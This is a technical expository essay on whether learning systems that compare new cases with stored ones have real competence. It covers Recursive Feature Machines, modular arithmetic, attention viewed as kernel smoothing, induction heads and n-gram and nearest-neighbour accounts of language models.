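Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, gave an ordinary kernel machine a way of revising its own measure. They called the result a Recursive Feature Machine. Its kernel is

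$$K_M(x,z)=e^{-\gamma\,\lVert x-z\rVert_M},\qquad \lVert x-z\rVert_M^2=(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)$$

where γ is a constant and M is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each input number. At the start M has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which makes the distance the ordinary straight-line one and the kernel a standard fixed kernel, the Laplace kernel. The machine then repeats these steps:

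1. *Fit.* Using the current M, find coefficients $\alpha_i$ so that $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK_M(x,x_i)$ reproduces the training answers, exactly or nearly so.
2. *Differentiate.* At each training input, compute the gradient ∇f, which lists how fast the prediction changes as each input number changes.
3. *Average.* Replace M by the average gradient outer product,

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

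The entry of M in row j and column k is the average product of the prediction's sensitivities to inputs j and k. If the prediction doesn't depend on an input, that input's row and column are zero, and the new distance ignores it.

For f = x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere, so all four entries of M are 1 and the squared distance between two inputs is $(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)^2$, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in x₁ and x₂. Under this measure, (3,4) and (1,6) are at distance zero because they have the same sum. The off-diagonal entries make this possible, since diagonal entries can only stretch or shrink each coordinate separately.

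The other function is x₁x₂, with 30 inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). Averaging the gradient's outer products gives a matrix M with 1 in the diagonal entries for x₁ and x₂ and 0 everywhere else, because x₁x₂ averages to zero. M identifies the two relevant inputs but not how they combine. That has to come from the stored cases, and four are enough, one for each pattern of signs of x₁ and x₂.

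Both calculations use the gradient of the true function. The machine has only the gradient of its current fit, so its first M is no better than what a fixed kernel learned, and it must repeat the process to improve.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that neural networks learn features in much the same way. They conjecture that, for a layer with weights W, $W^\top W$ is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. In networks trained on 121 tasks, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) objects that nobody has shown from first principles why this should hold. It derives a different condition that networks trained with a penalty on large weights must satisfy at convergence. A kernel machine that uses this condition to update M also learns modular arithmetic and does well on tabular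 data, so the success of Recursive Feature Machines is weak evidence that networks use the same update as these machines.

### Results against fixed kernels and networks

The 121 tasks are classification problems on tables of data, with about 29 columns on average. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report these mean accuracies:

| Method | Similarity measure | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Feature Machine | Learned | 85.37% |
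| Laplace kernel | Fixed | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | Fixed | 82.70% |
| Random forest (the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison) | None | 81.96% |
| Neural network | None stated, but its features are learned | 79.37% |

The Laplace kernel is the same machine without the updates to M, so learning the measure added 1.6 percentage points, a modest gain that tended to be larger on larger datasets. Straight-line distance presumably already works tolerably when a table has few columns, chosen because they seemed relevant. On a second benchmark, the machine did slightly better than XGBoost, a popular method built from many small decision trees, at classification (83.84% against 83.63%) and slightly worse at predicting quantities. A later version, *xRFM* (2025), adds a decision tree so that different parts of the data get different measures. Its developers claim that it matches or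 beats the best current results on such tables.

Learning the measure matters more when most of the input is irrelevant. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples of the x₁x₂ task, with noise added to the 30 inputs. The learned M concentrated on the first two inputs, and the machine did far better than either fixed kernel. According to their theory, if the answer is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r of d directions, a fixed kernel needs on the order of d^p examples to do better than always answering 0, while a kernel with the ideal M needs about r^p. For this task, these figures are 900 and 4, ignoring constants that could be large.

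Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing pictures. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used photographs of house numbers in which several digits may be visible and the task is to name the middle one. A fixed kernel counts a difference at the edge of the picture as much as one in the middle, so two photographs of a 7 with different neighbours can seem far apart. After five rounds, the learned M put its weight on the pixels of the central digit. Accuracy on new pictures was about 10% higher than with the Laplace kernel, 5% higher than with the tangent kernel, and similar to that of a trained network. M only determines which pixels matter, so recognising a 7 still depends on comparing those pixels with stored digits.

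### Learning modular arithmetic

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, applied Recursive Feature Machines to a larger version of the modulo-5 problem, with a modulus of 61 and therefore 3,721 pairs for addition. They encoded each number as a row of 61 digits, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else, and joined the two rows of each pair end to end. This encoding makes all the numbers equally far apart, so 2 is no closer to 3 than to 40. With the starting M, the squared distance between two pairs is twice the number of addends in which they differ. The machine therefore started with the measure that produced wrong answers for all 20 sums in the small example.

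Mallinar and colleagues trained on a random subset of the pairs and tested on the rest. They trained the neural networks used for comparison on half of the pairs. Pasternak (2025), in *K-Inverse-RFM*, later repeated the work and trained both the machines and the networks on half. In a separate run with modulus 97, the machine's test accuracy rose sharply once the training set contained about a quarter of all pairs.

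The machine fitted its training pairs perfectly in every round. Its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for roughly the first eight rounds, then rose to 100% within a few more. The same happened for subtraction, multiplication and division. The training and test errors showed no sign of the coming jump, but M changed steadily throughout.

Here M is a 122 × 122 matrix. The blocks that relate first addends to each other, and second addends to each other, treat all numbers alike. For addition and subtraction, the blocks that relate first addends to second addends are striped in one of two ways. In a circulant block, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so an entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers. In the other type, the stripes run the opposite way and an entry depends only on the sum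 of its row and column numbers. In both cases, the measure now includes information missing from the input code, that the numbers come in an order and that 0 follows 60.

For multiplication, Mallinar and colleagues saw stripes in M only after they reordered its rows and columns so that multiplication became addition. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2, starting with exponent 0, run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 3, and the third power of 2 is 3, the remainder when 8 is divided by 5. Someone who didn't know this number theory could easily have concluded that the matrix had no structure.

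They then built a striped matrix with random values, used it to transform the inputs, and trained a kernel machine with a *fixed* Gaussian kernel on the result. This machine did better than the ones that had to learn the striped pattern. Apparently performance depends on the wrap-around pattern and not on the particular numbers in it. Whether training or a researcher supplied the pattern doesn't affect the quality of the answers, but it does affect which of them gets credit for those answers.

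### The relation to the Fourier method

Earlier studies had argued that neural networks solve modular addition by the Fourier multiplication algorithm. It extends the circle of the modulo-5 example to several circles at once. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus, and adding two numbers adds their angles. The score for a candidate answer ℓ is

$$y(\ell)=\frac1p\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-\ell)}{p}\Big)$$

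If ℓ is the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is 1. For any other ℓ, the cosines cancel and the score is 0. For example, with 3 + 4 modulo 5 and the wrong candidate ℓ = 3, the five cosines are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which add up to zero.

Circulant matrices are closely tied to these angles, because the Fourier transform (which converts a list of numbers into its components on the circles) turns any circulant matrix into a diagonal one. Mallinar and colleagues use this to prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks computes exactly the Fourier algorithm. The theorem assumes that the machine is trained on all the pairs and has a separate matrix for each possible answer, whereas their actual machines learned from part of the data with a single matrix. The theorem therefore shows that stripes can support the algorithm, but it is still a conjecture that the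 trained machines run it.

One can work the theorem's machine through by hand for subtraction modulo 5. Take the part of it that decides whether the answer is 1, and give it the pair (4,3), for which the answer is 1. The kernel values come out as follows:

| Stored pairs | Similarity to (4,3) | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 4 | 5/12 | 20/12 |
| The 8 others that begin with 2 or end with 0 | 1 each | −1/12 each | −8/12 |
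| The remaining 16, including (4,3) itself | 0 | Various | 0 |

The total is 12/12, or 1, which is correct. But the stored pair that counts most is (2,0), whose own answer is 2, and the similarity of (4,3) to itself is zero. By Hahn and Chater's criteria, under which similarity is greatest between identical items, this is hardly a similarity measure. The machine gets the right answer because the coefficients fit this measure, not because pairs with the same answer are next to each other, as they are on the single circle.

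The single circle would also work for modulus 61. Mallinar and colleagues write down such a solution, in which the prediction depends on only four directions in the input. Their kernel machines and neural networks instead learned striped matrices that use many more directions. In the networks, the correlation between $W^\top W$ and the square root of the average gradient outer product was above 0.92.

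### The relocation argument

These examples suggest an argument against deflation, which one could call the relocation argument because it moves the competence from the lookup into the measure:

1. Two systems store the same cases and use the same matching rule, and differ only in how they measure similarity.
2. One of them succeeds on a range of new cases where the other fails.
3. The measure therefore explains the difference in success.
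4. People discount lookup because storing cases and finding the closest takes very little ability.
5. This is no reason to discount the measure, which may take a great deal.
6. So a system that compares new cases with stored ones may still have the competence, and if it does, the measure is a good place to look for it.

The modulo-5 programs satisfy the first two premises exactly. Kernel machines satisfy the first less strictly, because fitting produces new coefficients whenever the similarity measure changes.

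Pasternak ran the closest thing to a clean experiment, corrupting some of the training answers for modular arithmetic. Neural networks kept more than 80% accuracy on the test pairs even when 32% of the training answers were wrong, while Recursive Feature Machines collapsed and ended up 68 percentage points behind. He then fitted a Laplace kernel machine on the features that a network's first layer had learned with 16% of its answers wrong. That machine was close to perfect at every noise level, better than the network itself. So a kernel machine can tolerate wrong answers if it has a good similarity measure, and the failure under noise is in learning that measure. Part of this advantage is artificial, because at 32% noise the machine was using features learned from cleaner answers. Features learned at 32% noise did worse, though still much better than a Recursive Feature Machine.

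The result doesn't hold everywhere. Pasternak also encoded each number by its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. With 3, 5 and 7, for example, 17 becomes (2, 2, 3). On multiplication in this code, a kernel machine using the network's first-layer features consistently performed worse than the whole network. So some of what the network had learned must be in its later layers, or in how they interact with the first.

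Premise 3 is weaker than it sounds. Even if the measure makes the difference between success and failure, it may not contain the competence. Glasses can make the difference between being able to read and not, but the ability to read isn't in the glasses. To find out whether the measure contains the competence, we have to look inside it. In the modulo-5 program, we can see the measure computing the sum. In the machine of Mallinar and colleagues' theorem, half of the computation is in the coefficients, and neither half is any use without the other. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that the competence is in the measure, although it still isn't in the lookup.

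The argument shows only that deflation fails, not that the system is competent. A learned similarity measure might also require very little ability, and the objections below are about whether it does.

### Whether a learned measure is only fitted statistics

A critic can reply that M is a product of curve fitting. The machine fits a function to examples, measures the function's slopes, averages them, and repeats. The critic can argue that if looking up stored cases deserves no credit, averaging slopes doesn't either.

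This correctly describes the training, but like the other arguments from origin, it doesn't settle what the finished measure can do. A machine that only stored the training pairs couldn't answer the held-out ones, and the trained machine gets all of them right. M isn't a table of answers either. Its 14,884 entries have room for all 3,721 answers, but a matrix of exactly the striped form that Mallinar and colleagues describe is determined by just 63 numbers: 61 for the stripes and two for the other blocks. The rest of the machine is much less compact. When trained on half the pairs, it stores about 1,860 of them, with 61 coefficients for each.

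The objection is stronger when we can identify which feature of the data the statistics reflect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the top left corner of photographs of planes and trucks, using one colour for planes and another for trucks. A Recursive Feature Machine started with 55.8% accuracy on new pictures, barely better than guessing, and reached 100% after a few rounds. By then, its M had concentrated on the pixels of the star. The measure had acquired the competence to tell the two stars apart, so it would be a mistake to credit the machine with recognising trucks.

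They found something similar without planting it. They trained a machine to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and its M put a lot of weight on the eyes. When they replaced the eyes in every test picture with those of one person, the machine did 39% worse. Replacing the lips in the same way made it only 6% worse. Perhaps people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up as well. Examining the learned measure deflates the machine's apparent competence here. If we had known only that training produced the measure, we would not have known that the machine relied on the eyes.

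The modular-arithmetic machine also has limits. It can't add 70 and 3 because its input encoding has no place for 70, and what it learned about modulus 61 doesn't transfer to modulus 67. Mallinar and colleagues describe the task as filling in the missing entries of a table, which captures the machine's competence more accurately than "arithmetic" without qualification.

The *learning procedure* is more fragile than the measure it produces. Pasternak drew the training pairs with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. The machines still fitted their training data perfectly, but their test accuracy dropped badly, while the networks were mostly unaffected unless he excluded a third of the possible answers. He partly fixed this by changing the training answers the machine fits to, which for wrong answers closed about 64% of the gap to the networks on average. It is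 therefore reasonable to object that the machine's training can easily go wrong, but this objection concerns the machine's competence at learning to add, and a machine that has already found the stripes can add very well.

### Whether similarity still has anything to do

The opposite objection is that the similarity measure may already compute the answer, in which case comparing an input with stored cases adds nothing. This happens with kernels defined by a model's outputs, which can represent any rule.

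Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a result that supports this complaint. Suppose the true function is linear, so that $f(x)=\beta^\top x$ for some list of numbers β. Its gradient is β everywhere, the average gradient outer product is $\beta\beta^\top$, and the plain product kernel with this M is

$$K_M(x,z)=x^\top\beta\,\beta^\top z=f(x)\,f(z)$$

This is the output-defined kernel, f(x)f(z), which they call the "ideal kernel". Here a procedure that learns from enough examples would arrive at a measure that contains the whole rule. A line of earlier research chose kernels by how closely they agreed with the ideal kernel. Those researchers wanted a measure to which the cases would add nothing.

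For x₁x₂ and for the house numbers, M only selects inputs. A machine that has found the two relevant inputs out of 30 still gives wrong answers if its stored cases are mislabeled, and it can learn the negative of the product with the same M. Its answers therefore depend on both M and similarity to the stored cases. Modular addition lies between these tasks and the linear case. The stripes in M supply the cyclic order of the numbers, but random stripes work as well as learned ones, so the coefficients fitted to the stored pairs, rather than M alone, must determine which number is the sum.

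So the complaint is right about some learned measures and wrong about others. Where it is right, it doesn't help the deflationist, because if a system's similarity measure computes the answer, then the system computes the answer and isn't merely comparing cases. The deflationist needs a system that gets its answers by comparing cases with a simple measure. A program that counts shared addends is one example, and it got all 20 sums wrong.

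## Attention as kernel smoothing over the prompt

Attention, the step in which a language model smooths over the tokens in its prompt, also compares items by a learned measure.

### From the attention formula to the smoother

For a single attention head, let x be the vector at the current position and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the vectors at the positions the head can use. The learned matrix $W_q$ turns x into the query, and $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn each $x_i$ into its key and its value. If queries and keys have d numbers each, the output is

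$$\sum_i \frac{e^{(W_qx)\cdot(W_kx_i)/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{(W_qx)\cdot(W_kx_j)/\sqrt d}}\;W_vx_i$$

Now define

$$K(x,x_i)=e^{(W_qx)\cdot(W_kx_i)/\sqrt d},\qquad y_i=W_vx_i$$

and the output becomes $\sum_i y_i\,K(x,x_i)/\sum_j K(x,x_j)$, which is the Nadaraya-Watson formula. The query represents the new item, the keys represent the stored items, and the values are the stored answers. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, set this out, and Shalizi, who worked it out for himself in 2023, thinks theirs was the first published statement of it.

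### A kernel that prefers a different item to an identical one

Shalizi requires a smoothing kernel to be largest for identical items, but the kernel with two matrices, which he lists as a possible choice, need not be. Take the vectors u = (1,0) and v = (0,1), leave out the division by √d, and suppose that $W_q$ leaves vectors unchanged while $W_k$ swaps their two coordinates. With u as the query,

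$$K(u,v)=e^{(1,0)\cdot(1,0)}=e\approx2.72,\qquad K(u,u)=e^{(1,0)\cdot(0,1)}=1$$

If the prompt contains one u and one v, the head at u gives v 73% of the weight and u itself 27%. Such a head could be useful if, for example, the first coordinate marks opening brackets and the second closing ones, because a closing bracket then gives most of its weight to opening brackets.

This kernel has only one of Hahn and Chater's three marks of similarity, which is that its values come in degrees. It matches a property of u with a different property of v, rather than a property they share. Identical items also needn't score highest, even when the query and key matrices leave vectors unchanged. If u has length 1, K(u,u) is then e and K(u,2u) is e².

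The swap kernel also has no feature space in the usual sense, because it isn't positive definite. With a coefficient of 1 for u and −1 for v, the sum $\sum c_ic_jK(x_i,x_j)$ is 1 − e − e + 1, or about −3.4. For kernels like this, Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, use two feature maps, one for queries and one for keys, and argue that attention can learn any kernel of this kind. A high score means that one item's query fits another item's key, and the two items may or may not be similar.

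Closeness between the vectors doesn't determine what counts as a match for a head either. Shalizi points out that one can change all the vectors drastically without affecting any prediction, provided the matrices change to compensate. For example, if we stretched the second coordinate of every vector tenfold and had both matrices shrink it again, v would lie much further from u, but every kernel value would be the same.

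To test whether models need separate matrices for queries and keys, Tsai and colleagues trained small models to translate German into English and to predict the next word. They tried several kernels, each with separate matrices and with a single shared one. A higher BLEU score means a translation is closer to a human one, and a lower perplexity means better next-word prediction.

| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
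|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard attention) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Sharing the matrix made little difference. The Gaussian kernel with a shared matrix never ranks another item above an identical one, and it did about as well as standard attention. These were small models from 2019, and they shared the matrix only when comparing the tokens' content, not their positions. But the result makes it hard to claim that attention works so well because its kernel isn't a proper similarity measure.

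### Several heads and several layers

A single head can only average, but an attention layer can go beyond the range of the stored values even before the feed-forward layer, because the matrix that combines the heads can subtract one head's output from another's. For a 20 km taxi ride, a narrow smoother predicts 23 euros and a very wide one predicts 15. Twice the first prediction minus the second is 31 euros, which is more than any stored fare.

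The second attention layer smooths over vectors that the first layer has rewritten, and each of these can contain information about other positions. The induction head depends on this. When a token recurs, the head finds what followed it last time and predicts the same. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) established the induction head as a mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

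Suppose the prompt is "cat dog hen cat". The circuit then works like this:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at each position gives nearly all its weight to the position just before and copies that token into a separate part of the vector.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last position forms a query from that position's own token, "cat". Its keys come from the copied tokens.
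3. The values come from each position's own token, so the head mostly outputs the token that came after the earlier "cat".

With a score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, the second layer gives these shares:

| Position | Own token | Copied token | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | dog | cat | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | hen | dog | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | cat | hen | 0 | 0.7% |

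The model predicts "dog". Position 4 scores 0 against its own query because, as in the swap example, the keys use a part of the vector that the query does not. A single attention layer could not do this, because the key at position 2 would depend only on the word "dog" and its position, neither of which shows that "cat" came before.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing induction heads from small attention-only models damages in-context learning, and that the heads appear abruptly in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated. Even in a two-layer transformer, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that the queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first feed-forward layer, a component that induction heads don't need.

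Saying that a literal induction head "only smooths" does deflate its competence, because the head can only promote tokens that are already in the prompt, and only after an earlier token has recurred. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) applied this explanation to a network trained on transitive relationships (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C). The researchers suspected that the network was matching and copying instead of learning the transitive rule. They found previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second, which formed just as its error suddenly dropped.

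### A program made of averages

The programming language RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021, shows what a sequence of such steps can compute. For each position, its `select` operation marks which positions to use, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. `select` can mark any position, including later ones. Together the two operations act as an attention head with an all-or-nothing kernel. Other operations work on each position separately, as feed-forward layers do.

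This RASP program reverses a word:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1;
flip = select(indices, opp_index, ==);
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

Apply it to "stop", with positions numbered from 0 to 3:

1. To find the length, mark the first position with a 1 and the others with 0. Each position averages the marks over the whole word and gets 1/4. Taking the reciprocal gives 4.
2. Each position subtracts its own number and 1 from the length, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0.
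3. Each position selects the one whose number it has just computed and averages the letters there. There is only one letter to average, so the program copies it, and the result is "pots".

The program uses the first average only to count and the second only to copy. A small change makes it sort instead. Each position counts how many letters in the word come earlier in the alphabet than its own, which gives 2 for s, 3 for t, 0 for o and 1 for p. Each position then selects the letter whose count equals the position's number, which produces "opst".

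Both programs do all their attention by kernel smoothing, so knowing that a program smooths doesn't tell us whether it reverses or sorts. That depends on what each step compares and what earlier steps have written. The number of layers also limits a program, since one with two attention steps can't do a task that takes ten successive look-ups unless there is a shorter way to do it. But this limit comes from depth and would apply equally to steps that didn't average.

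Even linear regression can be described as attention. Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, rewrites a regression's prediction as a weighted sum of the stored answers. Each answer's weight is the dot product of the new item and the stored one after a transformation fitted to the data. For the three taxi receipts and a ride of 20 km, with a constant term included, the weights are −2.737, −0.105 and 3.842. Multiplying them by the fares of 8, 14 and 23 euros and adding the results gives 65 euros, the correct fare. The regression can extrapolate because this simplified form of attention leaves out the softmax, so weights can be negative.

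The identity also supports a more careful deflationary argument. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) suggests that because attention has almost the form of kernel regression, transformers are naturally suited to comparing a new case directly with the examples in the prompt. According to the paper, researchers regard such solutions as shortcuts that may fail on unfamiliar prompts. Training plausibly tends to find these shortcuts, but how widely they work depends on what the attention heads compare.

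### Heads that match on roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a task that a literal induction head can't solve. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an incomplete third, made of random tokens and all following the pattern ABA or all following ABB. For instance, after "cat sun cat" and "door ink door", "lamp sky" should continue with "lamp". A marker separates the items, and the prompt ends with one. The tokens after earlier markers are "sun", "cat", "ink", "door" and "sky", so copying one of them would never give "lamp". Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, got 95% of 2,000 prompts right.

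Yang and colleagues traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the last item of each complete example. They give most weight to the earlier item with the same token, but what they pass on is mainly that item's place in the example.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They give most weight to the last items of the complete examples and predict the role of the missing item.
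- *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the token that has this role in the incomplete example and copy it.

To test whether the first two groups encode roles, Yang and colleagues paired prompts such as "cat sun cat … lamp sky" and "sun cat cat … sky lamp". The correct answer to both is "lamp", which is the first item of the final pair in one prompt and the second item in the other. They copied the output of individual heads from the second prompt into a run on the first. If a head encoded the token, the answer should stay the same, but if it encoded the role, the answer should move towards "sky". A fairly small number of heads moved the answer this way. When they removed the highest-scoring heads of each group, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers as a control, it fell to zero only after almost all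 the heads were gone.

Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated only 0.13 with scores for ordinary induction heads, so these seem to be different heads. The symbolic induction scores correlated 0.82 with scores for "function vectors", internal vectors that encode the task demonstrated in the prompt.

The evidence comes from one simple kind of task, and the copying experiments used only 20 prompts. The first two groups' outputs also kept some information about the particular tokens, so Yang and colleagues say the model probably implements the scheme only approximately. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found three heads with the same characteristics in the first layer of a model trained for that study. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a pretrained model whose induction heads match on a feature of the item's class.

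The results in Yang and colleagues' paper are evidence against retrieval by surface resemblance. Random tokens in one example don't resemble those in the next, so the model can do the task without such resemblance. Yang and colleagues consider the results strikingly at odds with calling language models "approximate retrieval" engines, but the third group of heads plainly retrieves, and all three groups are kernel smoothers. The heads also use intermediate states that stand for roles, so the model doesn't lack the relevant structure, at least for this task. It can still only answer with a token from the prompt, but the task requires nothing else.

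### Similarity that the prompt rearranges

A prompt can also change which items are close to each other inside a model. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the words visited by a random walk. They gave this sequence to Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much probability the model assigned to the current word's neighbours on the grid. They also used a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal grid of 30.

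They then averaged the model's internal vectors for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the two directions in which the averages varied most. Given a long enough walk, the plot showed the grid. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as one would expect from their meanings, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were on the ring. To measure the effect, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

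$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word i, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbours have similar vectors. The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. When the words were the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the ordinary week. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the model still did well on the task.

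Park and colleagues considered whether the model simply repeats neighbours it has already seen. If each token were a random draw from n words, the chance that a given word has appeared among l tokens would be $1-\big(\tfrac{n-1}{n}\big)^l$. For 50 words, that is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. They rejected this explanation because the model's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly. But the formula assumes perfect copying after one sighting, and an induction head might need more repetitions before it overrides the model's other tendencies.

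Arditi (2026) revived the copying explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Successive words in a walk are always neighbours, so a model can always make a valid step by predicting the word that followed the current one last time. Removing the heads in the induction circuits substantially reduced performance. Arditi also argues that these circuits can explain the geometry.

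A small calculation shows how copying could do that. Suppose ten words on a ring start with unit vectors at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between any two is 2. A previous-token head adds the vector of the word just visited, which is the left neighbour half the time and the right neighbour the other half. On average, each word's vector gains half of each neighbour's vector. The squared distance becomes 1 between neighbours, 2.5 between words two steps apart and 3 between words further apart. The vectors now reflect the ring, even though the model has only copied the previous token and need not use the ring for anything.

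In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome replicated Park and colleagues' main finding and tried to reconcile it with Arditi's. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) also found that the geometry forms, but that models often can't use it flexibly. We would expect this if the geometry were a by-product, but we would see much the same result if it were a real map that later layers can't use well.

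Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, defend a mixed account. They gave Llama-3.1-8B interleaved walks on a grid and a ring of the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the model's vectors at once, in separate directions. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. Their measure of alignment is less convincing. Lower energy should mean a better match with the ring, but the energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew.

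They also replaced the vector at the last position of one prompt with the one from a prompt about the other graph. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for one graph over the other, as expected, since the last position's vector there largely determines the next word. The replacement also made the model favour neighbouring pairs that the receiving prompt had never shown, though the other prompt presumably had. Better evidence comes from adding one fixed direction, the average difference between grid and ring contexts, to the vectors in new ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the difference in preference, whereas random directions had almost no effect. A single direction can hardly contain a separate list of neighbours for each word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and some representation of the overall structure work in parallel.

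If Arditi is right about smoothing, we no longer have a reason to credit the model with a map of the graph, because it can do the task by finding earlier occurrences of a word and copying what followed. A cleaner test would leave one connection of the grid out of the walk and measure how much probability the model gives to that step. A model that only copies should give it almost none, while a model with a usable map should give it a good deal, since the other connections determine where the two words belong.

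## Which similarity to the training text predicts model outputs

People who say that a language model answers from similar cases usually mean passages in its training text, not items in the prompt. Two passages could count as similar because they share a string of words, because the model's internal vectors for them are close together, or because training on one would change the model's output for the other. Researchers have tried each of these measures, mostly on models that are small by today's standards.

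### Counting word sequences

The simplest measure is shared wording. A program looks for earlier occurrences of the last few words and counts what came next. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared such counts with the predictions of real transformers. He allowed three treatments of each of the last seven tokens: keep it, drop it, or accept any token in its place. This gives 378 different rules. For a pattern α, the rule gives the next token t the probability

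$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#\{\alpha t\}}{\#\{\alpha *\}}$$

which is the number of times t followed the pattern in the training text, divided by the number of times anything did.

To predict the word after "the tired dog", one rule searches the training text for all three words, another drops "tired" and searches for "the dog", and a third allows any word between "the" and "dog". If the training text contains "the tired dog" 10 times and "slept" follows it 6 times, the first rule gives "slept" a probability of 60%.

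Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia. He then checked how often a rule's most probable token matched the model's on new text.

| Rules available | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: look up the longest recent string that occurs in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
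| Best rule that uses only the most recent tokens, unbroken | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the first row contains predictions made in advance. For the others, Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the model's output. He calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because nobody can tell beforehand which one will fit. He also points out that a large enough set of rules would match any output. For example, if every word in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, the agreement would be 100%.

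As a safeguard, he also measured the distance between the full probability distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The best of the 378 rules had an average distance from the model of 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for the fixed rule. The extra rules bring the description closer to the model, but the fit on Wikipedia is still rather loose.

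The agreement figures also need a baseline because much of the text is easy to predict. The TinyStories model itself guessed the next token correctly about 70% of the time. Two good predictors will often agree on easy text even if they work quite differently, so 79% agreement is weak evidence about the model's inner structure.

Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders and gave them about 6,000 seven-token strings. When the copies agreed with one another, a rule usually matched their predictions, even if the string was rare in the training text. The rules matched poorly where the copies disagreed, which is partly unavoidable because no single rule can match five different predictions. He suggests treating the disagreements as noise, which seems reasonable for isolated seven-token strings but would be harder to defend for long prompts.

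During training, the model's predictions first moved towards the simple rules. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. Nguyen thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of asking for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that similar rules might still work if they counted categories of words instead of the words themselves. Those rules would no longer measure shared wording, and someone would have to find out which categories the model uses.

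### Nearest neighbours in a model's own vectors

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that really does look up similar training cases. It works like this:

1. Train a transformer in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Run it over the training text once more. At every position, store the vector that enters the last feed-forward layer (1,024 numbers), together with the word that actually came next. For their main test, this made 103 million pairs.
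3. For a new context, compute the same kind of vector and find the 1,024 stored vectors closest to it.
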